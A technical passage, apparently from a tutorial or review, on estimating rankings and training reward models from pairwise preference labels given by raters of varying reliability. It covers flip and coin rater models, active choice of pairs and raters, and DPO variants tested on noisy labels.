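Aczel and colleagues tested calibration differently, by simulating two equally good items 10,000 times and counting how often their 99% intervals failed to overlap, which would wrongly suggest a real difference. This happened slightly less than 1% of the time for BBQ and Crowd-BT, and about 0.1% of the time for the model that ignores rater quality. They concluded that that model's intervals are too wide, but the right target depends on how the errors in the two scores are related. It is 1% if the errors mirror each other exactly and about 0.03% if they are independent. Calculating the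 probability that one item is better than another is safer than checking whether their intervals overlap.

Resampling the raters and refitting shows whether a few raters determine the result. If the top item changes in 40% of the samples, we shouldn't announce a winner. Aczel and colleagues advise caution with this check when earlier answers influenced which pairs were shown next, because a resampled data set no longer follows the rule that produced the original.

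Plotting each rater's estimated reliability against their number of labels can reveal two problems. If raters with three or four labels have estimates near 0 or 1, the Beta prior is too weak. If the busiest raters have low estimates, they may be clicking quickly to earn more, and much of the data may be nearly worthless.

Another check is whether raters with higher estimated quality agree more with the final ranking. Aczel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between estimated quality and agreement for screened raters and 0.72 for unscreened ones. Such a correlation suggests that the code works, but the check is partly circular because the model estimates quality from agreement. A better test is to compare each rater's estimated quality with their results on gold questions, or with their agreement with a ranking fitted to everyone else's labels.

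### Mistakes that raters share

All four checks compare labels with other labels, so they miss errors that most raters share. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer longer chatbot responses even when the extra text is wrong. The model gives high scores to long responses and high reliabilities to those eight raters. It predicts held-out labels well because the raters make the same mistake there. Its probabilities are well calibrated, resampling the raters rarely changes the ranking, and the plot of reliability against labels shows nothing unusual.

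The model assumes that raters err independently given the scores and reliabilities. Under that assumption, eight people would rarely make the same mistake on pair after pair, so only good quality can explain their agreement.

The model most underestimates the raters who notice the wrong text. Suppose Farah has a Beta(4,1) prior and disagrees with the majority on ten pairs whose order is nearly certain under the model. Her posterior is then about Beta(4,11), with a mean of 0.27. The flip model now treats each of her labels as evidence against the response she prefers, at odds of 11 to 4, so her correct judgments reinforce the majority's error. The coin model would only ignore her labels. The same thing can happen to a rater who makes no mistakes but whose preferences differ from the majority's.

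Only outside information can reveal a shared error, and ordinary gold questions may not be enough. If the better response in every gold pair is also the longer one, all eight raters will pass. To catch the bias, the organisers have to suspect it beforehand and include pairs where the longer response is clearly worse, which Farah would judge correctly and the other eight would get wrong.

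## Choosing the next pair and the next rater

Gold questions and ordinary comparisons share the same label budget. With ten items, a hundred labels give only about two for each of the 45 pairs, so we need to choose carefully which pairs to label. Close pairs need more labels than easy ones, but we don't know which pairs are close until we have collected some labels. Reliable raters give more information per label than careless ones, but we also need labels to identify them.

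Chen, Jiao and Lin treat choosing the next pair and rater as a sequence of decisions. At each step we choose two items and a rater, pay for one label, and update. The goal is to maximize the expected Kendall's tau when the money runs out.

In principle, we could find the best plan by working backwards from the last label, but there are far too many situations to plan for. Even if every rater were fully reliable, 100 labels on ten items could produce more than 10⁵⁵ different tables of wins and losses. Chen, Jiao and Lin could compute the best plan for at most four items.

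### Looking one label ahead

Their alternative is a knowledge gradient policy, which chooses each question as if it were the last. For every combination of a pair (i, j) and a rater, it does the following:

1. Predict the label. If the rater's mean reliability is m, the rater picks i with probability m × α_i/(α_i+α_j) + (1−m) × α_j/(α_i+α_j).
2. Pretend that the rater picked i. Update the item parameters by moment matching, sort the items, and compute the expected tau of the new ranking. Then do the same for j.
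3. Average the two results, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and subtract the current expected tau. The difference is the expected gain.

The policy asks the question with the largest gain, updates the items and the rater with the real answer, and starts again. (Anyone coding the simpler version for fully reliable raters should know that the paper prints the weight α_i/(α_i+α_j) for both answers. The second should be α_j/(α_i+α_j).)

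Suppose items A, B and C have α = (2, 2, 1) after earlier labels, so A and B are tied and C is behind. The expected tau is 0.667. The table gives the gain from one more label, computed from the exact posterior. The algorithm's figures differ slightly because it uses moment matching.

| Rater's mean reliability | Ask A against B | Ask A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
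| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.015 |

When A and B are tied, comparing them directly is the most informative. Comparing A with C still helps, because A's result is indirect evidence about whether A is better than B. A rater who usually picks the worse item is as informative as one who picks the better item equally often, because the update inverts the first rater's labels.

This calculation uses only the mean of the rater's Beta distribution. A newcomer with Beta(4,1) and a veteran with Beta(40,10) both have mean 0.8, so they offer the same gain on every question, although one label would teach us much more about the newcomer. The policy therefore never selects a question to test a rater, and we learn about raters only as a by-product of asking about items.

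### What one step misses

A single label can raise the expected tau only if some possible answer would change the ranking. Take α = (3, 2, 1), where the expected tau is 0.771, and suppose we could ask Dana, with her Beta(4,1) prior, about A and C. She would pick A with probability 0.65, which would raise the probability that A is really better from 0.875 to 0.918. She would pick C with probability 0.35, which would lower it to 0.795. These average to the current value of 0.875, and the probabilities for the other pairs also average to their current values. Since A, B, C remains the best ranking whichever item she picks, the gain in expected tau is exactly zero.

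The expected gain is also zero for the other two questions we could ask Dana, even though the ranking is far from certain. Two labels for B over A, from two raters like Dana, would put B ahead. A policy that looked two labels ahead would therefore assign some value to that question, but this one assigns none because it considers only the next label. When every exact gain is zero, the choice of the next question depends on small errors in the moment matching.

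*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014), an earlier paper on sorting items into two classes, reports that the plain knowledge gradient is not consistent, meaning that it can fail to reach the right answer even with an unlimited budget. The paper's remedy is an optimistic version that scores each question by the better of its two possible outcomes instead of their average. In the example above, asking Dana about A and C would then score about 0.034, the rise in expected tau if she picks A. The consistency result may not carry over to rankings, but the optimistic score at least avoids a table full of zeros.

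### Crowd-BT's information gain

Crowd-BT, which came first, chooses the questions whose answers are likely to change our beliefs the most. Its Bayesian version gives each item's log score a normal distribution and each rater's reliability a Beta distribution. For each possible label, Chen and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the new distributions differ from the old ones. They add the divergences for the two items to γ times the divergence for the rater, then average this total over the two labels.

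The weight γ sets how much effort the project puts into testing raters. With γ = 0, we choose pairs only for what they teach us about the items. A large γ favours pairs whose order we already know, because the labels on those pairs show whether a rater is reliable. Close pairs tell us almost nothing about the rater, as we saw with Dana's first label.

In a simulation with many good raters and some bad ones, accuracy with γ = 0 rose quickly and then fell as more labels arrived, because too many pairs went to bad raters. With γ = 30, accuracy rose slowly at first because most of the first few hundred labels were spent testing raters. γ = 5 worked well and clearly beat random choice. When nearly all the raters were good, testing them was unnecessary and γ = 0 or 1 did best. Chen and colleagues suggest γ = 5 for a tight budget and γ = 10 for an ample one, or starting with a high γ and halving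 it after each quarter of the budget.

They also tried the rule on the reading-difficulty labels. The table shows how many labels each strategy needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy any method achieved with all 12,728 labels.

| Share of best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

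With γ = 5, the project would have needed about a fifth as many labels as with random selection. Testing raters helped only at the highest level of accuracy, which is consistent with the crowd already being fairly good.

Chen, Jiao and Lin object that information gain is a heuristic with no clear objective. A label can shift our beliefs a great deal without improving the ranking, whereas the knowledge gradient counts only improvements in expected tau. The criticism is fair, but the knowledge gradient has the opposite weakness, since it ignores any benefit that would come later.

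### The 2016 experiments

Chen, Jiao and Lin first simulated fully reliable raters, with 100 labels for 10 items and 1,000 labels for 100 items, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The knowledge gradient was more accurate than the other methods at every budget. Random choice was nearly as accurate at first, but the gap grew with more labels. Rank centrality, a different ranking method, was also much more accurate with the pairs the knowledge gradient chose than with random pairs, so the advantage doesn't come only from the Dirichlet update.

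The policy moved labels towards close pairs, selecting some pairs of neighbouring items ten times as often as distant pairs. In another simulation, the two best of ten items had nearly equal scores, as did the two worst, and the labels concentrated on those two pairs. This is appropriate for raising tau, which penalises every misordered pair equally. A project that only needs the best item should instead use the probability of picking it correctly, because using expected tau would waste labels on the order of the worst two.

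They then gave the simulated raters reliabilities drawn from Beta(4,1), with 10 items and 10 raters in one setting and 100 items and 50 raters in the other. The knowledge gradient again did best, especially at low budgets. To see how pairs were divided among raters, they fixed 15 raters with reliabilities evenly spaced from 0.4 to 1 and collected 250 labels on 10 items. More reliable raters received more pairs on average, but this trend is limited because no rater may see the same pair twice. Ten items give only 45 pairs, so even if the best rater were known from the start, collecting 250 labels would take at least six raters.

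In the 100-item setting, Crowd-BT did worse than random choice. Chen, Jiao and Lin attribute this to the difficulty of balancing testing raters against learning about items when the pool is large. But they ran Crowd-BT with γ = 1, and the Crowd-BT paper reports that values from 5 to 10 could do much better than 0 or 1, although elsewhere it recommends anything from 1 to 10. The result is therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned Crowd-BT.

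The test on real data used a smaller version of the reading-difficulty data, with 7,898 comparisons of 491 paragraphs by 217 workers. The knowledge gradient's lead was largest when the budget was small, and Crowd-BT and rank centrality later reached similar accuracy. Some of this catching up was inevitable, because the strategies could only choose among existing labels and any two of them would end up with the same labels if they ran long enough. Those labels covered only about 0.03% of the possible combinations of a pair and a worker. A live project would give the policy much more choice, but would also expose it to problems that don't appear in a test on stored labels.

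### Raters who wait, leave or tire

One of those problems is computing time. Choosing a question took 0.038 seconds with 10 items and 10 raters, 0.82 seconds with 25 items and 20 raters, and 41 seconds with 100 items and 50 raters. The last is a long time to keep a paid worker waiting, although Chen, Jiao and Lin call the method fast enough for online use. At 41 seconds per question, collecting a thousand labels would take over 11 hours of computing, though newer machines would reduce this.

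It would also help to stop choosing the rater. On a crowdsourcing site we usually can't call on a particular person anyway, because people arrive when they like. If we take whoever has just arrived and search only for the best pair, the 100-item search shrinks from 247,500 combinations to 4,950. The time falls by much less. In the simulations with fully reliable raters, where the policy searched only over pairs, a step with 100 items still took 22 seconds. Poor raters who arrive would also get work, so we would need to turn away anyone below a minimum reliability.

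*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes the reverse order, common in general labelling work, of picking the most useful question first and then the person expected to answer it best. It also takes raters' mood and fatigue into account. This matters for any policy that sends most of the work to a few good raters, because the model assumes that their reliability stays constant. The 40-judgment cap in the reading-difficulty project was mainly there to stop a few prolific raters from dominating the data, but such a cap also limits fatigue.

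Another way to avoid waiting is to send out questions in batches. Chen, Jiao and Lin suggest sending the B questions with the highest gains together. But each gain is computed as if its question were the only one. If two items are tied, the top ten questions may well be that same pair put to ten raters, even though another pair would have become more valuable after three answers. A simple fix is to limit how often each pair can appear in a batch.

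### Raters written off too early

Because the policy ranks raters only by their means, one unlucky label can keep a good rater from being assigned any more questions. Suppose 50 new raters start at Beta(4,1), and the current odds of A over C are 3 to 1 and are correct. A fully reliable rater will pick C a quarter of the time. If one rater does so, that label lowers their mean from 0.80 to 0.76, as in Dana's case, while the other 49 stay at 0.80. For any question, the policy will now rank each of those 49 who hasn't answered it above the unlucky rater. If the unlucky rater gets no more questions, their mean can recover only if other raters' labels prompt a refit that changes our estimates for A and C.

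Huang and colleagues point out that estimating reliability together with the true preferences avoids unfairly penalising people who received many ambiguous comparisons. The agreement weight gives similar protection here, but not when the policy reacts to any drop in estimated reliability. A stronger prior makes the drop smaller but doesn't change the order of the raters.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues mention in the Crowd-BT paper ignoring the scores with a small probability and asking a random rater a random question, which gives every rater an occasional second chance. We can also guarantee each new rater a minimum number of comparisons, including a few gold questions, before the policy chooses between raters.

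### Choosing raters by topic

A rater who judges legal answers well may judge mathematical ones badly, and a single reliability per rater can't represent this difference. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) use the scaling model with a separate competence β for each rater on each topic. They model the reward of a response as a weighted sum of known features, and choose the comparison and the rater together using D-optimality. This criterion selects the combination that most shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights plausibly lie.

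This can lead to surprising choices of rater. For a pair whose rewards differ by d, the information in a label is proportional to

β² × σ(βd) × (1 − σ(βd)).

For a given d, a label provides the most information when βd is about 2.4, where the rater picks the better item about 92% of the time. If d = 4.8, a rater with β = 0.5 provides more than twice as much information as one with β = 1. The more competent rater nearly always picks the better item, so the label provides little information about how much better it is. Under the flip model, the knowledge gradient would never favor the rater whose accuracy is closer to 50%, because that rater's label is just a noisier copy of the other's.

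Liu and colleagues report better reward estimates than existing methods produce, in simulations and on language-model data that includes labels from identified raters. However, their main theory assumes that every β is known. In practice they estimate the β's from earlier labels, so a new project would first have to collect some labels.

Active selection does not always help with human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection for several methods of learning rewards. With simulated, error-free labels, its own active method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. But with crowd-sourced human labels, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better with active selection than with random. This may be partly because the paper's method assumes a single annotator, but the experiment doesn't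 isolate the cause. The result is a good reason to compare active and random selection in any new project before expecting to need fewer labels based on simulations alone.

### Checking labels that weren't chosen at random

Adaptive selection also complicates the checks we run afterwards. Suppose fully reliable raters prefer A to B 60% of the time. We ask one rater, and ask a second only if the first picked B. Over many such pairs, A's share of each pair's labels would average 72%, although every rater answered honestly. This happens because we stop at 100% for A when the first rater picks A, but collect a second label that can raise A's share when the first rater picks B.

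This does not affect the exact posterior. As long as the choice of question depended only on earlier labels, the selection rule contributes a factor that doesn't involve the scores or reliabilities, so it cancels. Dividing total wins by total labels across those pairs also gives the correct 60%.

Resampling the raters can also mislead when earlier answers determine which comparisons we request, which is why Aczel and colleagues advise caution. If we drop the first rater from a resampled data set, we keep the later comparisons that we requested only because of that rater's answers. In a real repeat of the project, we would have requested different comparisons. The spread between resampled rankings therefore doesn't measure how much the ranking would vary if we ran the project again. In their later review, Liu and colleagues describe valid inference from adaptively collected comparisons and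 varied raters as a largely open problem.

One option is to simulate the whole project from the fitted model, including the selection policy, and see how much the final ranking varies. For 10 items, 10 raters and 100 labels, a thousand simulated projects would take about an hour at the speed Chen, Jiao and Lin report. This is impractical for 100 items. Any mistake in the fitted model also carries over into the simulation.

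A cheaper safeguard is to reserve perhaps a fifth of the budget for random pairs and random raters from the start. Those labels provide an unbiased held-out test and an unbiased estimate of how often raters agree. Random selection also brings back some raters the policy had stopped asking.

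## Training a reward model on labels of uneven reliability

Giving every item its own score works when the same items appear in many comparisons, as the 28 compressed images did in the study by Aczel and colleagues. In preference data for language models, most responses are compared with only one other response, because developers usually generate two responses to a prompt, collect one or a few labels, and move on to the next prompt.

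Giving each response a separate score then leaves almost nothing to pool. If Dana picks one of two responses that appear nowhere else in the data, her pick gets an expected win probability of 0.6, as in the earlier example. If the whole data set consisted of such pairs, with one label per pair from raters like Dana, every chosen response would get 0.6. We would also learn nothing about the raters from the labels, as with any evenly matched pair.

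### One network in place of many scores

A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text. It is a network r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns the log score used in the Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard construction, which adds a linear layer with a single output to a language model trained to follow instructions. The network uses the same weights for all pairs, so if raters preferred responses that answer the question asked on a hundred prompts, it can give such a response a high reward on a prompt that nobody has labelled.

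The Dirichlet prior no longer applies, because there is no fixed list of items whose scores could sum to one. The network's starting weights and the usual limits on training, such as making only one or two passes through the data, must keep the rewards from becoming extreme instead. The rater model is unchanged, with a reliability ρ and a Beta prior for each rater.

Sharing one network also makes it possible to compare raters who have no pairs in common. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, each simulated expert labels a separate set of pairs. The method can tell the experts apart without a second label on any pair, because it compares each expert's labels with a reward learned from all the experts' labels.

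### The loss and its gradient

Suppose Dana labels one response over another. Let Δ be the network's reward for the response she picked minus its reward for the other. With σ(Δ) as the win probability of her pick and σ(−Δ) as that of the other response, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the flip model gives her label:

L = −log(ρσ(Δ) + (1−ρ)σ(−Δ)).

With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ).

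Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so the slope of L tells us how hard a label pulls Δ upwards. The slope of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), and the slope of σ(−Δ) is the same with a minus sign. This gives

−dL/dΔ = (2ρ−1)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) / (ρσ(Δ) + (1−ρ)σ(−Δ)).

The agreement weight from the one-label update takes the form

η = ρσ(Δ) / (ρσ(Δ) + (1−ρ)σ(−Δ)).

If we subtract σ(Δ) from η and put everything over the common denominator, we get the expression for the pull again. So

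−dL/dΔ = η − σ(Δ).

With a soft label t in place of a definite winner, the ordinary loss is −t log σ(Δ) − (1−t) log σ(−Δ). Its negative derivative with respect to Δ is t − σ(Δ), so the flip model's gradient is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient with η as the soft label. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models this way and recomputes η for every batch of labels. The soft-label version gives the correct gradient only if η is treated as a constant when differentiating. Differentiating L directly avoids this problem.

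The simplest alternative is label smoothing, which gives every label the same soft target. With ρ = 0.8, the target is 0.8 whatever the network predicts. The table compares the three pulls.

| Reward gap Δ | η | Hard label | Label smoothing | Flip loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the network strongly agrees) | 0.99 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
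| −3 (the network strongly disagrees) | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

When the network has no preference, η equals ρ, so the flip loss and label smoothing give gradients of equal size with respect to Δ. The gradients differ once the network has learned a preference. With ρ = 0.8, a label that contradicts a gap of 3 gives a gradient of size 0.95 as a hard label, 0.75 with label smoothing and 0.12 under the flip loss. The flip loss gradient peaks at one third when Δ is −0.69 and shrinks as the disagreement grows beyond that.

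The gradient of the label-smoothing loss is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.8, which is a gap of 1.39. Training on this loss shrinks any larger gap, even when the label agrees with the network. The flip loss has no such limit. Luo and colleagues point out that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact loss for a known flip rate, so minimising it is not the same as fitting the flip model.

### Learning the reliabilities during training

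We also need ρ for each rater. Cao and colleagues set it to the average η of that rater's labels, which is the expectation-maximisation update. Because a full pass through the data after every step would be slow, they keep a running average. For each rater in a batch, the new ρ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the average η in the batch.

This update has no prior, which is risky for raters with few labels. Suppose a rater has given one label, and the network gives that choice a probability of 0.3. If we hold the network fixed and repeat the update, ρ falls to zero. The running average may still be well above zero when a short training run ends, but then the estimate depends on how long we train.

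Adding a Beta prior turns this into BBQ's rater update, with η in place of γ. That update finds the most probable reliability rather than the mean. The Beta(4,1) density is highest at 1, so a new rater with that prior would start out as perfectly reliable. Beta(5,2) peaks at 0.8, and with that prior the estimated reliability of the rater in the example settles at about 0.76.

Another option is to learn ρ by gradient descent along with the network. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise emotions, fits its raters' reliabilities by gradient descent. It writes each one as the logistic function of an unrestricted number, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and adds a Beta(10,2) prior to stabilise the estimates when labels are scarce. It starts every reliability at 0.5, which would be a poor choice for the flip loss because 2ρ−1 is then zero and the rewards get no gradient until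 the prior has raised ρ.

### When the network is wrong and the rater is right

Discounting surprising labels helps when the network is right. If a good rater misclicks on an easy pair, a hard label pulls the reward model strongly towards the mistake. The flip loss with ρ = 0.8 reduces that pull to an eighth of its strength.

The same discount applies when the network is wrong. Suppose it has learned to reward length, and Farah correctly prefers a short response to a long one that contains an error. If the network scores the long response 3 higher, it takes eight labels like hers to match the gradient of one ordinary hard label. Each of her labels also has an η of only 0.17, so her estimated reliability falls and her later labels count for even less. Once that estimate drops below one half, the flip loss inverts her labels, as in the earlier example.

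When ρ is above one half and η is up to date, η is always larger than σ(Δ), so every label pulls at least a little towards the response that the rater picked. Cao and colleagues write that a strongly disbelieved label reverses the direction of training, but this can't happen under these conditions. A mislabelled pair can therefore be corrected only by other labels, through the shared weights, and the same is true when the network's own preference is wrong.

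The outcome depends heavily on what the network has learned before the discounts become large. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* starts the reward at zero everywhere, so all experts initially have equal influence and the larger group sets the direction of learning. In its synthetic tests, the method learned the correct preference direction, rather than the reverse, in about 99% of the settings where reliable experts were in the majority. Cao and colleagues start from models that already follow instructions well, and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

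A reasonable precaution is to train with a fixed ρ at first and let the reliabilities change only once the network predicts held-out labels from trusted raters reasonably well. It also helps to have a trusted person check a random sample of the labels with the lowest η. If many of them are correct, the network is giving too little weight to correct dissenting labels, and more training is unlikely to fix the problem.

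### Two targets that are easy to confuse

Projects that collect enough labels on each pair can combine them before training and give the network one soft label per pair. That soft label can be either the expected win probability of the first response or the probability that its true score is higher. If the labels leave the two responses with α = (6, 4), these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.75, respectively.

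The expected win probability is the right training target because σ(Δ) represents it in the Bradley-Terry model. A target of 0.60 gives a reward gap of 0.41, whereas using the probability that the first response is better, 0.75, would give a gap of about 1.1. With more labels, at α = (60, 40), the expected win probability is still 0.60, but the probability that the first response is better rises to 0.98, which would give a gap of 3.8. The reward would then depend on the number of labels collected as well as on how much better the response was.

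We can filter pairs by the probability that one response is better. If we keep only pairs whose order is at least 90% certain, we drop the pair at (6, 4) and keep the one at (60, 40). We should still train on the pair we keep with a target of 0.60, because a hard label would train the reward model to predict a large difference between the responses when we are only confident of a small one.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, even raters who make no errors often choose the response with the lower reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 Bradley-Terry labels went against the true rewards, with no further rater error added. Counting those labels as mistakes would make the raters appear only 66% reliable. Removing them would train the network as if every narrow preference were unanimous.

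Combining labels before training works badly when each pair has only one or two. The Dirichlet prior then pulls every target towards one half, and the network learns small reward gaps even for obvious pairs, as with the data set where every target ended up at 0.6. In that case it is better to train on the individual labels with the flip loss. We shouldn't use both corrections together, because the flip loss would again discount a soft target that already allows for rater error.

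### Tests with errors that researchers added

Most recent tests use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy. Δ is the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the loss and gradient above still apply.

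Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They then used a reward model to compare this language model's responses with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unaltered labels. A win rate of 50% means the added errors did no net harm.

| Training method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
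|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing and rDPO both received the true error rate. rDPO adjusts the loss so that on average it equals the loss on correct labels. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, the method Luo and colleagues propose, instead adjust each comparison according to how much the model's prediction differs from the label.

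Label smoothing did worse than no correction, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a response should beat its rival 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94. If 20% of labels are reversed, the response wins only 77% of the labels, and training on hard labels gives a gap of 1.21. Smoothing each label to 0.8 lowers the average target to 0.66 and shrinks the gap further, to 0.67. The flip loss with ρ = 0.8 would recover the gap of 2.94, given enough labels.

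A higher win rate doesn't prove that a method has identified the bad labels. Even with 30% of the labels reversed, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both produced better models than DPO did on clean labels. Yet when 20% of the labels were wrong, only 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on them, as it would have done by chance. For RW-DPO the share was 43%, but its win rate was about the same. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been reversed, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to come from a milder training signal rather than from finding errors.

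Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider labels from ordinary chatbot users, who occasionally see two responses to their own question and click on one. The company can't insert gold questions or get a second opinion on a private prompt. Cai and Li instead generate the two responses with a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's response more often, while careless users pick it about half the time.

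They use the coin model with a separate q for each user and set the win probability to the share of comparisons that the stronger model should win. They use expectation-maximisation to estimate the distribution of q across users, and then use that distribution to estimate each user's likely q. This requires only the number of times each user chose the stronger model, not the text of the responses. If the stronger model should win 98% of the time, a user with q = 0.98 picks it 97% of the time and a user with q = 0.2 picks it 60% of the time. Fifty clicks are enough to tell these users apart fairly well. If the two models are equally good, both users pick each model half the time, so their clicks can't be used to measure attention.

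Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. They used a reward model to make the attentive choices and made the rest at random, so all the errors were artificial. They then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one of three sets of labels: those from all users, those from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attention, or those filtered by the users' true attention. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original model.

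| Expected win rate of the stronger model | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering improved the trained model as well as the accuracy of its labels whenever the two response generators differed in quality. In another run on different prompts, the gain was only one percentage point, from 67% to 68%. The best cut-off removed more users when more of them were careless.

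The main weakness is the assumption that the expected win rate is known and the same for everybody. Someone who asks simple questions that both models answer well might prefer the stronger model only 60% of the time, even while paying full attention. Their clicks would look just like those of the careless user above, and the filter would remove them. The same could happen to a user who prefers the weaker model's style.

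### Tests with real disagreement

Cao and colleagues tested the flip loss on preference data without adding errors. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against reference answers, with an adjustment for length. For Llama-3-8B, the adjusted win rate was 40.8% with plain DPO, 41.3% with label smoothing and 44.1% with the flip loss. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 28.5%, 29.7% and 35.5%. But with another training method, CPO, label smoothing did slightly better than the flip loss on Mistral.

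The seven-point gain on Mistral is probably an overestimate. It came from a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave adjusted win rates of about 31%, only two or three points above plain DPO. Because the main results use the best setting, and the settings were compared on the same benchmark, a new project should expect a gain closer to two or three points.

Huang and colleagues also worked with real disagreement, in two data sets where several people judged the helpfulness of each pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 that they used has 11,824 pairs. Their method, RGPO, first fits Dawid-Skene confusion matrices, with ties as a third category, and uses them to find the most probable true category for each pair. It then drops the ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed.

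The weight depends on a consistency score s, which is 0 when the reliability-weighted votes are evenly split and 1 when they are unanimous:

weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1).

With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one still gets 0.50. For equally reliable raters, a 5-to-0 vote counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3-to-2 vote, which is a fairly gentle correction. Weighting only scales a pair's gradient, so a hard label at half weight keeps pushing the reward gap upwards, whereas a soft label of 0.6 stops pushing it up once it reaches 0.41.

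The baseline used a simple majority vote and equal weights. With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from the baseline's 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. For the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, the adjusted win rate rose by about one point and the Arena-Hard win rate fell by about one. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO. On HelpSteer2, SimPO training lowered Llama's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3% with the baseline and to 25.6% with RGPO.

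Most of the benefit came from the confusion matrices. Llama's adjusted win rate was 37.5% with the matrices alone and 35.8% with the consistency weights alone, which was almost the same as with plain DPO. The matrices also raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Removing doubtful pairs therefore explains part of the benefit. Huang and colleagues also tried dropping the pairs on which the raters had said they were least confident, but this was less effective than estimating reliability, with an adjusted win rate of 36.1%.

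### Labels from a small language model

The rater can also be a model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small reward model, with half a billion parameters or fewer, on 30% of a human-labelled data set. They then used it to label the other 70% and trained a larger language model on those labels.

If the small model gives its preferred response a win probability p, the pair gets a weight of 2p − 1, so p = 0.6 gives a weight of 0.2 and p = 0.95 gives 0.9. This weight has the same form as the factor 2ρ − 1 in the flip model, but it varies from pair to pair and comes from a single labeller's confidence. The weighting will work well only if the small model is right more often when it is more confident.

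The labelling errors were already in the data. The small models agreed with the human labels on only about 63% to 69% of pairs. To test the trained policies, a separate reward model compared each one's responses with those of the same model before preference training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an average of 70.6% over four data sets with weighted labels and 65.1% with all the human labels. For a smaller OPT model, the averages were 68.8% and 66.4%, although the human labels gave a better score on one data set.

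These figures don't show that a small model judges better than people. Before preference training, each larger model learned to imitate the preferred responses, which were chosen by the small model in one case and by people in the other. The two policies were therefore measured against different starting points, and a weaker starting point is easier to beat. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

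The comparison with earlier work on small labellers has a similar problem. The earlier method trained its small model differently, and the model's labels agreed with people only about 55% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the new method. Better labels may explain much of the difference in the final policies. The comparison with filtering is cleaner because both sides used the same labeller. Weighting all the pairs gave an average of 72.3%, while keeping only the most confident 30% gave 68.5%. So when the confidence scores are informative, it seems better to give doubtful pairs less weight than to discard them.

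All three studies found that the trained policies improved, as well as the accuracy of the labels, but automatic judges or reward models scored the policies. If the raters and the judge both favor long or confident answers, a policy can score higher without being more useful to people.

### What is lost without rater identifiers

Many public preference data sets don't record who gave each label, but we can still fit one reliability for the whole crowd. Cao and colleagues did this for their main experiments, treating all the labels as coming from a single "virtual annotator". If raters are assigned to pairs at random, the right value is the raters' average reliability, weighted by how many labels each gave, because the flip likelihood is linear in ρ.

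Using the average reliability for every label is correct but wastes information. When two responses are close, a label of reliability ρ carries information about the reward gap in proportion to (2ρ−1)². Suppose half the labels come from fully reliable raters and half from spammers. If we know which are which, the average label carries half as much information as a perfect one. If we know only that the average reliability is 0.75, each label carries a quarter as much, so we need twice as many labels for the same precision. If a fifth of the labels come from completely reversed raters and the rest from reliable ones, we need nearly three times as many labels without rater identifiers, because we can't tell which ones to invert.

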